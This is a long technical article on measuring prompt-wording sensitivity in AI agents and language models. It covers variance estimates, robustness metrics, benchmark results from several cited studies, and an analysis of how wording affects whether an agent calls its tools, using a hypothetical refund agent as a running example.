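If teams measure fragility by the range of results across phrasings, a team that tests 20 phrasings will tend to report a more fragile agent than a team that tests five, even if both have the same agent. Extra phrasings make the variance estimate more precise without tending to raise it. The range is still useful for finding the phrasing that needs attention, as long as the team confirms the result with new runs, because the runs that singled out a phrasing as the worst probably included some bad luck.

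### Adding more tasks

A realistic test covers many tasks, which adds another source of variation. Some refunds are harder than others, and a phrasing may cause trouble with a part-refund but not with a broken kettle. A mixed-effects model estimates these effects together, with each result modelled as an overall average plus an effect of the task, an effect of the phrasing, an effect of that phrasing on that task, and chance. Pass-or-fail results usually call for the logistic version, which expresses the variances in log-odds instead of success rates. The shop can estimate a general effect of phrasing only if the same styles of wording, such as "casual" or "formal", recur across tasks. If each task has its own unrelated paraphrases, the shop has to model each phrasing as specific to its task.

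A mixed-effects model suits a tester who wants to separate several sources of variation, has a few missing runs, or wants to generalise to phrasings outside the set. But generalising from a few phrasings is risky. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with simulated data in which three models score 120 short texts under four versions of the instructions, five times each. The estimated variance between versions was 0.053, but the 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore advises using six to ten checked paraphrases, though a release decision may need a different number.

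The same simulation shows that repeating a single prompt can make a score look more reliable than it is. Repeated scores from one model and prompt had an agreement of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement. On a comparable scale, the reliability of one score was 0.74 once other acceptable prompts and models counted as sources of error. Running the same prompt five times raised it to 0.78, while running four prompts once each raised it to 0.84. Because Kishore chose the variances, these figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't describe any real model.

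A bootstrap over tasks is simpler and suits a narrower question, such as how much worse phrasing 5 would do than phrasing 1 on similar tasks. The tester draws tasks at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the difference. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. The tester must keep all of a task's phrasings and runs together in each draw, because runs of the same task resemble each other. When Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 coding problems five times each, about 80% of the problems were either solved every time or failed every time. Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems. For the same 99 problems, the interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because differences in difficulty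 were counted as chance variation.

Comparing phrasings on the same tasks also makes the test more sensitive, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. Wang gives figures for two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a tester treats the two models' scores as unrelated, they need a difference of about 11 points to rule out chance. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated runs reduces this to 2–4 points. However, a bootstrap over tasks keeps the phrasings fixed, so its interval accounts for how results vary across tasks but not across wordings.

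The crossed design also works when the outcome is a quantity, such as how much an agent reasons. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) measured the amount of reasoning by three models on six coding tasks under 25 versions of the prompt, repeating each combination three times. Four phrasings of an instruction to try several approaches all increased the amount of reasoning, to between 3.0 times the baseline for the concise phrasing and 6.7 times for the verbose one. Control texts of matching length left it almost unchanged. The instruction's meaning therefore determined the direction of the effect, while its wording changed the size by a factor of about two.

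### When the average hides the changes

Average accuracy can stay the same while results on individual tasks change. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 requests that required correct tool calls. At temperature 0, each model received the standard prompt ten times and each of four altered versions five times. The alterations removed extra spaces, put labels around the request or added a general instruction about using tools, so not all of them were strict paraphrases. Average accuracy barely differed between versions: 71–73% for Llama 3.1 8B, 82% for Llama 3.3 70B and 80–82% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

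Chen and colleagues report that changing the prompt produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeating it. This ratio is misleading because it compares the spread of individual results with the spread of averages over 150 requests, and averages vary much less. Their appendix allows a fairer comparison. For pass-or-fail results with similar averages, squaring the standard deviation of the differences gives roughly the share of results that changed.

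| Model | Results that changed between identical runs | Results that changed between prompt versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1–0.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0–1.2% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

By this measure, wording affected Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash more than chance would explain, but Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour varied no more than it did when the wording stayed the same. The test covered only isolated tool calls, so it doesn't show whether such small differences would build up over a longer run.

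### Four wordings of a strict output format

*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, an April 2026 workshop paper by Maiti and Chowdhury, reported much larger effects. Eight open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters sorted 4,000 short news items into four categories. A base prompt and three paraphrases required the answer as JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The JSON had to contain exactly three fields: the category, a phrase of 5 to 10 words copied from the article, and a list of three shorter copied phrases. Each model ran every wording three times at temperature 0.2. The table shows how often the answer met all the rules for the three fields.

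| Model | Base | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 0.7% | 58.0% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0% | 8.8% | 15.2% | 44.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% | 40.8% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 40.5% | 40.2% | 44.9% | 46.5% |

Chance can't explain the falls for Qwen and Llama. Each percentage comes from 12,000 answers, and repeating the base prompt gave the same verdict on validity all three times for 91.4% of Qwen's items and 80.5% of Llama's. Maiti and Chowdhury compare rates of agreement and don't split the variance, but the formula above can be applied to their published percentages. It gives a standard deviation between wordings of about 29 points for Qwen and 1 point for Mistral, with a negligible correction for chance for both.

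The choice of category was much more stable. Qwen gave the same category under the base prompt and each paraphrase for 94–95% of items, compared with 97.7% across all three base runs. In one example, it correctly labelled an article "Sports" under paraphrase 1 but left out the brackets around the list of phrases, which made the JSON invalid. A test of category accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect of wording.

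The paper's rates of agreement on validity are harder to use. By the printed definition, two answers agree only if both are valid, yet Mistral's agreement is about 70% when only 43% of its base answers were valid. The figures for repeated runs seem to count shared failures differently, so one set should not be subtracted from the other. Maiti and Chowdhury also report stability across repeats only for the base prompt, and the paraphrases might have made some models less consistent. They limited answers to 150 tokens, which could have cut off the JSON if a wording prompted a model to explain itself first.

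### Is the scoring at fault?

Some of the sensitivity in published results comes from the scoring, not the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and compared two ways of scoring the answers. Conventional methods checked which answer option the model gave the highest probability, or matched its text against a reference by fixed rules. Under one such rule, "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference is "50 years". Under the alternative, another language model judged whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

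The choice of scoring method sometimes made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across templates of 0.28 under conventional scoring and 0.005 under the judge. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 with conventional scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On a mathematics benchmark, the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the judge's. This supports the claim that crude scoring caused much of the apparent sensitivity to wording.

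Yet the same study contains evidence that models respond to wording. For each benchmark, three people marked one model's answers to 50 questions. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Gains on some questions must have offset losses on others, as they did in the tool-calling test. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the study didn't include repeated runs of each template.

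Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, used the same questions to test the effects of scoring and tool use. They gave six open models five wordings and measured the wording spread for each pair of models, which is the range of their accuracy difference across the wordings. On questions about networks, reading the model's choice from a dedicated answer line instead of its first token cut the median spread from 0.25 to 0.05, so the spread it removed was an artefact of scoring. On questions about molecules and music, the same change had almost no effect on the spread.

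The median spread on the molecule questions was 0.17 when the models could call tools and 0.02 when the prompt already contained the tool's report. The difference came largely from whether the model called the tool. When asked to count the heavy atoms in one molecule, Qwen3-8B used the counting tool under four wordings and was right each time. Under the remaining wording, it tried to count in prose without calling the tool and got the answer wrong, an error that better scoring would not remove.

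A judge model can also add variation. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) had 25 judge models assess 880 items under two wordings of the instructions, and repeated the identical instructions as a control. Compared with this control, rewording lowered judges' agreement with themselves by an average of 18 points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by 3 to 6 points on the three tasks with only two possible answers. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), rerunning a judge on fixed traces gave success rates with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.95 points, similar to the 0.7 to 1.2 points from rerunning the agents.

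The JudgeSense results also show that subtracting agreement rates can make an inconsistent judge look robust to wording. On coherence, Claude Haiku's judgements agreed 99.8% of the time on identical instructions and 79.2% across wordings, a loss of about 21 points. One DeepSeek V4 Flash set-up lost only 0.2 points, from 63.0% to 62.8%, but its judgements already varied so much on identical instructions that rewording could do little to lower agreement further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the difference when a judge's agreement on identical instructions is below 90%. The shop should likewise look at both rates before concluding that an erratic agent is robust to wording.

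### Agents scored by end state

According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent succeeds in τ-bench only if it changes the database to match the expected outcome. Hua and colleagues' objection mostly doesn't apply here, because the score doesn't depend on how the agent words its reply. If a refund goes through under one phrasing of the request and not under another, grading the reply more leniently won't change the result.

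The objection still applies wherever an agent test compares text. Chen and colleagues checked tool calls against lists of accepted values, and they acknowledge that this can reject a correct call written in an unexpected way. The same can happen in a database test. If issue_refund stores a reason and the test checks for "arrived broken", an agent that enters "damaged on arrival" will fail the test even though it made the right payment. The shop can avoid this by comparing only the fields that matter, such as the order, the amount and the number of refunds.

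But a failure under strict scoring rules can also be a real failure. A lenient judge would have accepted Qwen's list without brackets because its meaning was clear, but a program that had to read the list could have rejected it. If an agent's tool call is rejected in this way, the refund may never be made.

End-state scoring can also hide an effect of wording. The refund agent skips verify_identity only under phrasing B, and all the variance in its identity checks comes from the phrasing. But if it always pays correctly, its success rate doesn't vary with phrasing.

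## How far success rates move with the wording

Most studies that reword requests count how many tasks the agent still completes. The effect they report depends on both the agent and the method used to turn those counts into a score. Two agents with the same average success rate can serve customers very differently, and a common measure of robustness can equal 1 even when rewording changes the outcome of many tasks.

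### Five measures of success

Suppose one request has M phrasings, and again let pᵢ be the true success rate under phrasing i. The shop can summarise these rates in several ways, each of which measures something different.

| Measure | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | Average of pᵢ | How often does the agent succeed if customers use all the phrasings equally often? |
| Worst-phrasing success | Smallest pᵢ | How often does it succeed for customers who use the least successful phrasing? |
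| Prompt robustness | Accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1 | How much of the original score survives rewording? |
| pass^k on one phrasing | pᵢ multiplied by itself k times | If the agent gets the same message k times, how likely is it to succeed every time? |
| Success on every phrasing | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M | If M customers each use a different phrasing, how likely is it that all of them succeed? |

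The calculations for the last two assume that one run's result doesn't affect another's.

An erratic agent and a brittle agent can both have a mean success rate of 90% across ten phrasings. The erratic agent succeeds 90% of the time under every phrasing, while the brittle agent always succeeds under nine phrasings and always fails under the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Brittle agent |
|---|---|---|
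| Mean success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Worst-phrasing success | 0.90 | 0 |
| pass^8 on a phrasing picked at random | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Success on all ten phrasings, once each | 0.35 | 0 |

Suppose one of ten phrasings is picked at random and run eight times. The erratic agent, which has a 90% chance of success on every run, succeeds on all eight with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The brittle agent, which always succeeds on nine of the phrasings and always fails on the tenth, succeeds on all eight with probability 0.9. If each phrasing is run once instead, the erratic agent succeeds on all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, while the brittle agent always fails on the tenth.

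A single run under a random phrasing has the same total variance, 0.09, for either agent. All of the variance comes from differences between runs of the same phrasing for the erratic agent, and from differences between phrasings for the brittle agent. A tester who repeats one message will therefore usually prefer the brittle agent, while one who tries every wording once will prefer the erratic agent.

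The two agents also need different remedies. If the erratic agent fails, the customer can send the same message again, which brings the chance of success within two attempts to 99%. Repeating the message never helps with the brittle agent. Any other phrasing in the set would work, but the customer has no way of knowing this. The brittle agent is probably easier for an engineer to repair, because the same phrasing fails every time.

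Some of these measures depend heavily on the set of phrasings. With 20 phrasings instead of ten, the erratic agent's chance of succeeding on all of them falls from 0.35 to 0.12, although the agent is no worse. Mean success also depends on how often people use each phrasing. If only one customer in a hundred writes like the tenth phrasing, the brittle agent succeeds for 99% of customers, and weighting the phrasings equally understates its success rate.

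### What prompt robustness can miss

Prompt robustness compares two averages, so gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others, as they did in the tool-calling test. If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, then fails ten of those after rewording but solves ten others, its prompt robustness is still 1.

Averaging over paraphrases can hide a loss in the same way. If the agent scores 80% on the original wording, 90% on each of four paraphrases and 40% on a fifth, its average on the paraphrases is 80% and its prompt robustness is again 1, but it will fail about 60% of the time for anyone who writes like the fifth paraphrase.

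The cap hides any overall improvement from rewording. If the agent loses 10 tasks and gains 20, the ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125, which the cap reduces to 1. Gains also matter because they may come from a paraphrase that gave away part of the answer, as the reworded Eiffel Tower question did.

With noisy results, the cap can also produce an apparent loss. If wording has no effect, chance will push the ratio above 1 about as often as below it. The cap lowers values above 1 to 1 but leaves the rest unchanged, so the average score is below 1. If the uncapped ratio has a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the expected score is about 0.98.

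An agent can also have a high ratio and still perform badly. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the model a prompt robustness of 1.000 and an accuracy of 20.5%. The model fails about four tasks in five in the original wording, and rewording doesn't lower its accuracy further. A tester can avoid most of these problems by also reporting the original accuracy, the result for each paraphrase, and how many tasks changed from pass to fail and from fail to pass, along with repeated runs to show how many would have changed by chance.

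### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The full airline set has 50 tasks, but an earlier review had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong reference answers. In the reworded runs, the agents received casual paraphrases that GPT-4o had written.

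They also measured fault robustness, by making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and environment robustness, by renaming parts of the tools and changing the format of their data. Both scores use the same capped ratio as prompt robustness.

These technical disturbances had little effect on most agents' accuracy. On GAIA, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists fault robustness of at least 0.95 for 14 of the 15 agents and environment robustness of at least 0.91 for all of them. Prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82. The median agent's accuracy therefore fell by nearly a fifth when the questions were worded casually.

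Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive. One possible explanation is that a broken tool returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, whereas an agent that misreads a question gets no such signal. But the comparison depends on how strong each disturbance was, and the researchers acknowledge that their technical faults cover only a small part of what can go wrong in practice. Some of the paraphrases also changed the task, so part of the loss may not be due to wording.

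The table shows results for seven of the models, in order of GAIA accuracy. The Gemini figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and the GPT-5.5 figures come from Princeton's *Agent* page and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA prompt robustness | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.66 | 20.5% | 1.00 |
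| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 60.3% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.69 | 59.0% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.82 | 71.8% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 79.5% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.86 | 82.1% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.88 | 80.8% | 0.92 |

The τ-bench figures for GPT-5.2 come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The GAIA figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku come from matching each model's τ-bench results with its averages over both benchmarks in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

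Claude 3 Haiku has a perfect prompt robustness score on τ-bench and the lowest of all 15 agents on GAIA, so prompt robustness isn't a fixed property of a model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structure of the tasks matters. An airline agent in τ-bench has few sensible actions to choose from, so a slight misreading will often lead to the same booking. A GAIA agent that misreads a question may start a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

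This explanation fits Claude 3 Haiku and the two GPT models, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which did slightly worse on τ-bench than on GAIA. Scoring may explain some of the difference between the benchmarks. GAIA requires an exact match with the reference answer, so an agent can find the right fact and still fail if a casual paraphrase makes the requested format less clear. τ-bench avoids this problem because its score comes from the database.

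### How much of the Princeton result could be chance

Each of the 26 τ-bench tasks is worth almost 4 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score of 0.92 corresponds to a fall of 6.5 points, or less than two tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.84 corresponds to a fall of 13 points, or about three and a half tasks.

The published figures also allow a rough check of whether chance differences between runs could explain the falls in accuracy. Princeton's outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded on each task. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), it also gives the average chance variance, p(1 − p). The τ-bench accuracies in the table are all multiples of 1/78, which suggests three runs of each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five. If the reworded test had at least as many runs, the fall in accuracy has a standard error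 of roughly 4 points for both Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall is about three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's is less than twice, which leaves more doubt. Both comparisons apply only to these 26 tasks, and results for new tasks would be less certain.

The choice of tasks can change a prompt robustness score as much as the choice of model. Princeton lists a score of 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full set of 50 airline tasks and 0.79 on the 26 checked ones. That difference of 0.13 is the same as the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the checked tasks. A buyer who compared one model's score on the full set with another's on the checked set could easily misjudge which model is more robust.

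Anyone choosing an agent for its tolerance of wording should also check its prompt robustness score as well as its overall ranking. The agent that ranks first for overall reliability on GAIA has a prompt robustness of only 0.77. Overall reliability is the average of three dimensions, and prompt robustness is one of three components of one of them. It therefore makes up a ninth of the overall score, and a fall from 1 to 0.77 lowers that score by less than 0.03.

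In late November 2026, Princeton's tracker still listed the same 15 agents. It described Claude Opus 4.8 as not yet tested and had no results for newer models.

### ReliabilityBench

Gupta also reworded requests to agents, but used 20 tasks and two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested each model in two scaffolds, ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. Gupta ran every combination of settings twice.

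Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% at the medium level of rewording. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. The medium level adds changes other than paraphrases, so wording may not be the only cause of these drops.

Judging by the number of runs, these percentages also seem to combine runs with and without deliberate tool failures. Each model had 160 runs at each level of rewording, and Gupta made some tools fail in half of them. Gemini's results correspond to 155 successes with the original requests and 141 with the altered ones. Each task contributed eight runs to each total, so failures on two tasks could account for all 14 lost successes. The experiment therefore shows a clear fall on these tasks, but it is weak evidence of how far success would fall on others.

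The comparison of scaffolds is weaker still. Gupta concludes that ReAct, the simpler scaffold, is more robust than Reflexion, because Gemini's success rate fell by 7.5 points with ReAct and by 10 with Reflexion. With 80 runs at each level, ReAct lost six successes and Reflexion lost eight. Gupta also writes that tool faults reduce success more steeply than rewording does, but reports falls of the same size for tool faults, 7.5% and 10%.

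### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark that is also based on success on every version of a task. It has 544 simple prompts in groups of four, called families. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts in a family are closely related questions rather than paraphrases, so the correct answer can differ between them. The models answered in a single turn without tools, because the researchers wanted to exclude the effects of a scaffold.

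The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They answered all four prompts in a family correctly for 80.5% to 92.4% of families, with an average of 85.8%. If a model gets each prompt right with probability p and its errors are independent, it will get all four right with probability p⁴, which is 85% for p = 0.96 and 92% for p = 0.98. The family scores therefore seem, at first, close to what independent errors would produce.

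The match is probably a coincidence. The chance of at least one error among four prompts can't exceed the sum of their four error rates. With one attempt at each prompt, a model that is right 96% of the time should therefore get all four right in at least 84% of families, yet the lowest family score among the five models was 80.5%. The family score must require more than one correct answer per prompt, which fits the researchers' aim of testing repeated runs and related prompts together. If it requires four correct answers to each of the four prompts, independent errors would give a score of p¹⁶, or 52% to 72%. The models scored much higher, which would mean that their errors cluster in a minority of families and that they resemble the brittle agent more than the erratic one.

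The scores also don't show how often models fail on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that suit a test of weak points. They built each family around a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and they looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but a shop whose customers write about refunds has little need for that skill. The benchmark does show that a model can score 96% or more on single attempts and still fail repeatedly on particular questions, and the shop should check whether its own model does the same when customers phrase a request differently.

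### Evidence that wording matters less

RealSWE found that casual style alone had no statistically significant effect on coding agents. Its results may differ from Princeton's because RealSWE protected technical text, while in the Princeton study GPT-4o had much more freedom to alter GAIA questions, where losing a single detail can change the answer.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite a 2026 study by Zhou and others as finding that paraphrasing affects agents with tools comparatively little. Tools can make an agent less sensitive to wording if it always calls them, because a calculator gives the same result however the customer phrased the question. They help less if the wording affects whether the agent calls them, as it did in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's own test with molecules.

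Research on simulated participants raises the possibility that an agent's design matters more than wording. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, used ten models to play the participants in 12 published psychology and economics studies. They compared four designs, which gave the model no added instructions, an instruction to act as a human participant, demographic details, or a life story. The main score estimates the probability that the simulated and human results support the same conclusion, with 1 meaning full agreement.

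Changing the design moved a model's score by 0.01 to 0.11. For Gemini 3 Flash, adding a life story lowered the overall score from 0.54 to 0.48, but the changes were much larger on some types of study. Agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on studies of individual thinking and fell from 0.51 to 0.20 on studies of strategic games, so the best design depends on the task.

However, this comparison can't show whether design or wording matters more, because it used the same study materials for every design and did not test paraphrases of them. The designs are also changes to the prompt, and most add information. The participants only answered questions and did not call tools, so they were not agents in the sense used here.

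The same study includes a case where a good simulation should respond to wording. People tend to choose a safe option when the question describes the outcomes as gains, and a risky one when it describes equivalent outcomes as losses. A simulated participant that gave the same answer to both questions would fail to reproduce this effect. A refund agent, by contrast, should give customers the same service whether they describe a kettle as "half working" or "half broken".

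### Will better models solve the problem?

The argument that capable models will become robust to wording without special effort starts from the fact that a model that succeeds at everything succeeds under every phrasing. The argument partly holds for imperfect models too. Suppose customers use M phrasings equally often and the agent's average failure rate is f. The failure rates of the phrasings add up to M × f, so no phrasing can fail more often than that. With ten phrasings, an average success rate of 0.90 still allows one phrasing to fail every time. An average of 0.99 guarantees at least 0.90 under the worst phrasing, and an average of 0.999 guarantees at least 0.99.

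A high average success rate guarantees less about any one phrasing as the number of phrasings grows. With 1,000 equally common phrasings, an agent can succeed 99.9% of the time and still fail every time on one of them. A shop that looks at its refunds in total may accept that, but a customer who always uses that phrasing is less likely to.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would make separate tests of reliability unnecessary, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic benchmarks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Two agents with equal accuracy can also need different safeguards. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, engineers can find those tasks and send them to a person, which they can't do if it fails on different tasks each time.

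The Princeton results give some support to the optimistic view that newer models are less sensitive to wording. On both benchmarks, GPT-5.5 has higher prompt robustness than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3.1 Pro than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Humanity's First Exam, the gap between how often models succeed at least once and how often they succeed consistently ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points, and the model with the highest rate of consistent success has the smallest gap.

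Prompt robustness, the share of its score that a model keeps after rewording, has risen partly because newer models start from higher scores. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5% and kept 82% of that after rewording, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.2% and kept 88%. The newer model solved far more tasks under either wording, but both models lost about 9.5 percentage points. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, the loss grew slightly, from 9.5 to 10.7 points. It fell from 9.0 points for GPT-5.2 to 5.7 for GPT-5.5.

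Accuracy is a poor guide to prompt robustness across all 15 agents in Princeton's GAIA results. The correlation is about 0.4, which could be due to chance with so few agents. One agent with 34.4% accuracy has a prompt robustness of 1.00, while another with 68.5% accuracy has only 0.77. The capped ratio may partly explain this, since it can give a weak agent the maximum score of 1.00.

Some researchers argue that larger models are more fragile. de Zarzà and colleagues found that rewording 19 science problems left 79.6% of scores almost unchanged for Qwen3-30B, but only 69.7% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. The pattern was less clear for the two Hermes models. The larger one had more scores that stayed almost the same (67.1% compared with 50.7%), but its average change was also larger (0.109 compared with 0.086), so some of its scores must have changed a lot. The scores measured how closely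 the text of an answer resembled a reference solution, so a correct answer in different words could lose marks. The results show that size doesn't guarantee stability, but they don't establish that larger models make more mistakes after rewording.

Better models will probably be less sensitive to wording on any fixed set of tasks. In deployment, the improvement will depend on which tasks companies give their agents next. A shop whose agent handles simple refunds almost perfectly may then give it disputed charges and orders with several faulty items. The agent will probably succeed less often on these at first, and wording could again make more difference to the result.

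## Where in a run the wording takes effect

A success rate can show that one phrasing works worse than another, but an engineer fixing the agent also needs to know what the agent did differently. In each run, the agent decides whether to call a tool, chooses one, fills in its arguments, reads the result and decides whether to continue. A change in wording can affect any of these steps.

| Step | What the wording can change | Example from the refund agent |
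|---|---|---|
| Decision to call | Whether the agent uses a tool at all | "I was hoping something could be done about the kettle in order 4417" gets sympathy and no tool call |
| Choice of tool | Which of several plausible tools it uses | "Can I get my money back for order 4417?" leads only to check_policy |
| Arguments | The values it passes to the tool | "Order no. 4417" leads to a search for "no. 4417", which finds nothing |
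| Reading the result | Which part of the result it relies on | After a complaint about the courier, the agent uses the delivery date and overlooks the price |
| Decision to stop | Whether it finishes the job | The agent confirms that the order qualifies and ends without paying |

An early error can look like a later one. If the agent picks the wrong tool, its arguments will usually be wrong too, and an engineer who reads only the last error message may try to fix the arguments instead of the choice of tool.

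### Whether the agent calls a tool

The most detailed evidence on the decision to call a tool comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The questions covered molecules, graphs (networks of connected points), music, tables and mathematics. Each question was asked with five wordings of the surrounding instruction, while the text of the question itself stayed the same. For the multiple-choice questions, the wordings differed in the order of the question, data and options, and in the closing instruction, such as "Reply with a single letter" or "Respond with only the option letter".

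To find out which step caused the sensitivity, they ran the same questions under several conditions. The table gives the average accuracy of two of the models on molecules.

| Condition | What the model gets | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | No tools, but room to work out the answer | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Empty tools | Tools that always answer "no information" | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Tool loop | Working tools, with up to six calls | 0.92 | 0.75 |
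| Supplied report | The tool's answer, already in the prompt | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Both models answered almost every question correctly when the prompt contained the tool's answer. In the tool loop, they had to call the tool to get that answer, and Phi-4 often didn't. Qwen3-8B didn't call it on the heavy-atom question when the wording put the molecule before the question, and it was still counting atoms in prose when it reached its output limit. When the prompt included the count, Qwen3-8B answered that question correctly under all five wordings.

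On molecules, the median wording spread was 0.17 with the tool loop and 0.02 with the supplied report. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because repeating all of one model's molecule runs changed no pair's spread by more than about 0.01. In 4 of the 15 pairs, one model led by more than 5 points under one wording and trailed by more than 5 points under another.

### How call frequency determines accuracy

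Let c(w) be the share of runs under wording w in which the model calls a tool. Let a₁ be its accuracy in those runs and a₀ its accuracy in the others. Its overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two, which rearranges to

acc(w) = a₀ + c(w)(a₁ − a₀).

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.98 when it calls the tool (a₁) and 0.45 when it doesn't (a₀). If it calls the tool in 95% of runs, its overall accuracy is 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.53, or about 0.95. If a different wording leads it to call the tool in only 60% of runs, accuracy falls to about 0.77, even though the model is just as good at using the tool.

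The equation is true by definition, but a₁ − a₀ is not necessarily the benefit of a call, because the model may call the tool on different questions from those it answers alone. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Without the tool, the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, and with it, 98% of both. A call therefore raises accuracy by 0.48 on average. If the model calls only on hard questions, a₁ − a₀ is 0.98 − 0.90, or 0.08. If it calls only on easy ones, a₁ − a₀ is 0.98 − 0.10, or 0.88. To measure the effect of a call, a tester would have to test the same questions with the call forced and with it blocked.

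In practice, a₀ and a₁ can also change with the wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore split each change in accuracy into two parts. The part due to call frequency is

C(w) = ½ × (c(w) − c\*) × [(a₁(w) − a₀(w)) + (a₁\* − a₀\*)],

where the starred values pool all five wordings. For example, if the call frequency is 0.80 overall and 0.60 under one wording, and the accuracy gap is 0.54 overall and 0.50 under that wording, C(w) is −0.20 × 0.52, or about −0.10. Any remaining change comes from the model becoming more or less accurate with or without a call.

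By this measure, call frequency accounted for 94% of the variation across wordings in the differences between models on molecule tasks, 75% on graph tasks and 57% on music tasks, but only 6–7% on table and mathematics tasks. In the molecule and graph tasks, a tool could answer the question directly, so failing to call it usually hurt performance. The table and mathematics tools returned values that the model still had to combine, which left more room for differences at later steps.

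Call frequency can also stay steady while the questions that get a call change. On graphs, Mistral-Small-24B's frequency varied by only 6 points across the wordings, but for 38% of the questions it made a call under some wordings and not under others. A shop that monitored only how often its agent called verify_identity could miss a similar change in which customers the agent verified.

### Making the model call

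If missed calls cause the problem, making the model call the tool every time should solve it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested several ways of doing this on molecules. The middle columns of the table show how much each model's call frequency varied across wordings, in percentage points. The last column counts the comparisons (two models, one molecular notation) in which the tool loop gave a significantly wider spread than answering without tools.

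| Change | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B | Wider comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool loop | 43 | 27 | 22 | 10 of 12 |
| Refuse the first answer given without a call | 1 | 14 | 21 | 1 of 12 |
| Use the same closing clause in every wording | 35 | 21 | 8 | 7 of 12 |
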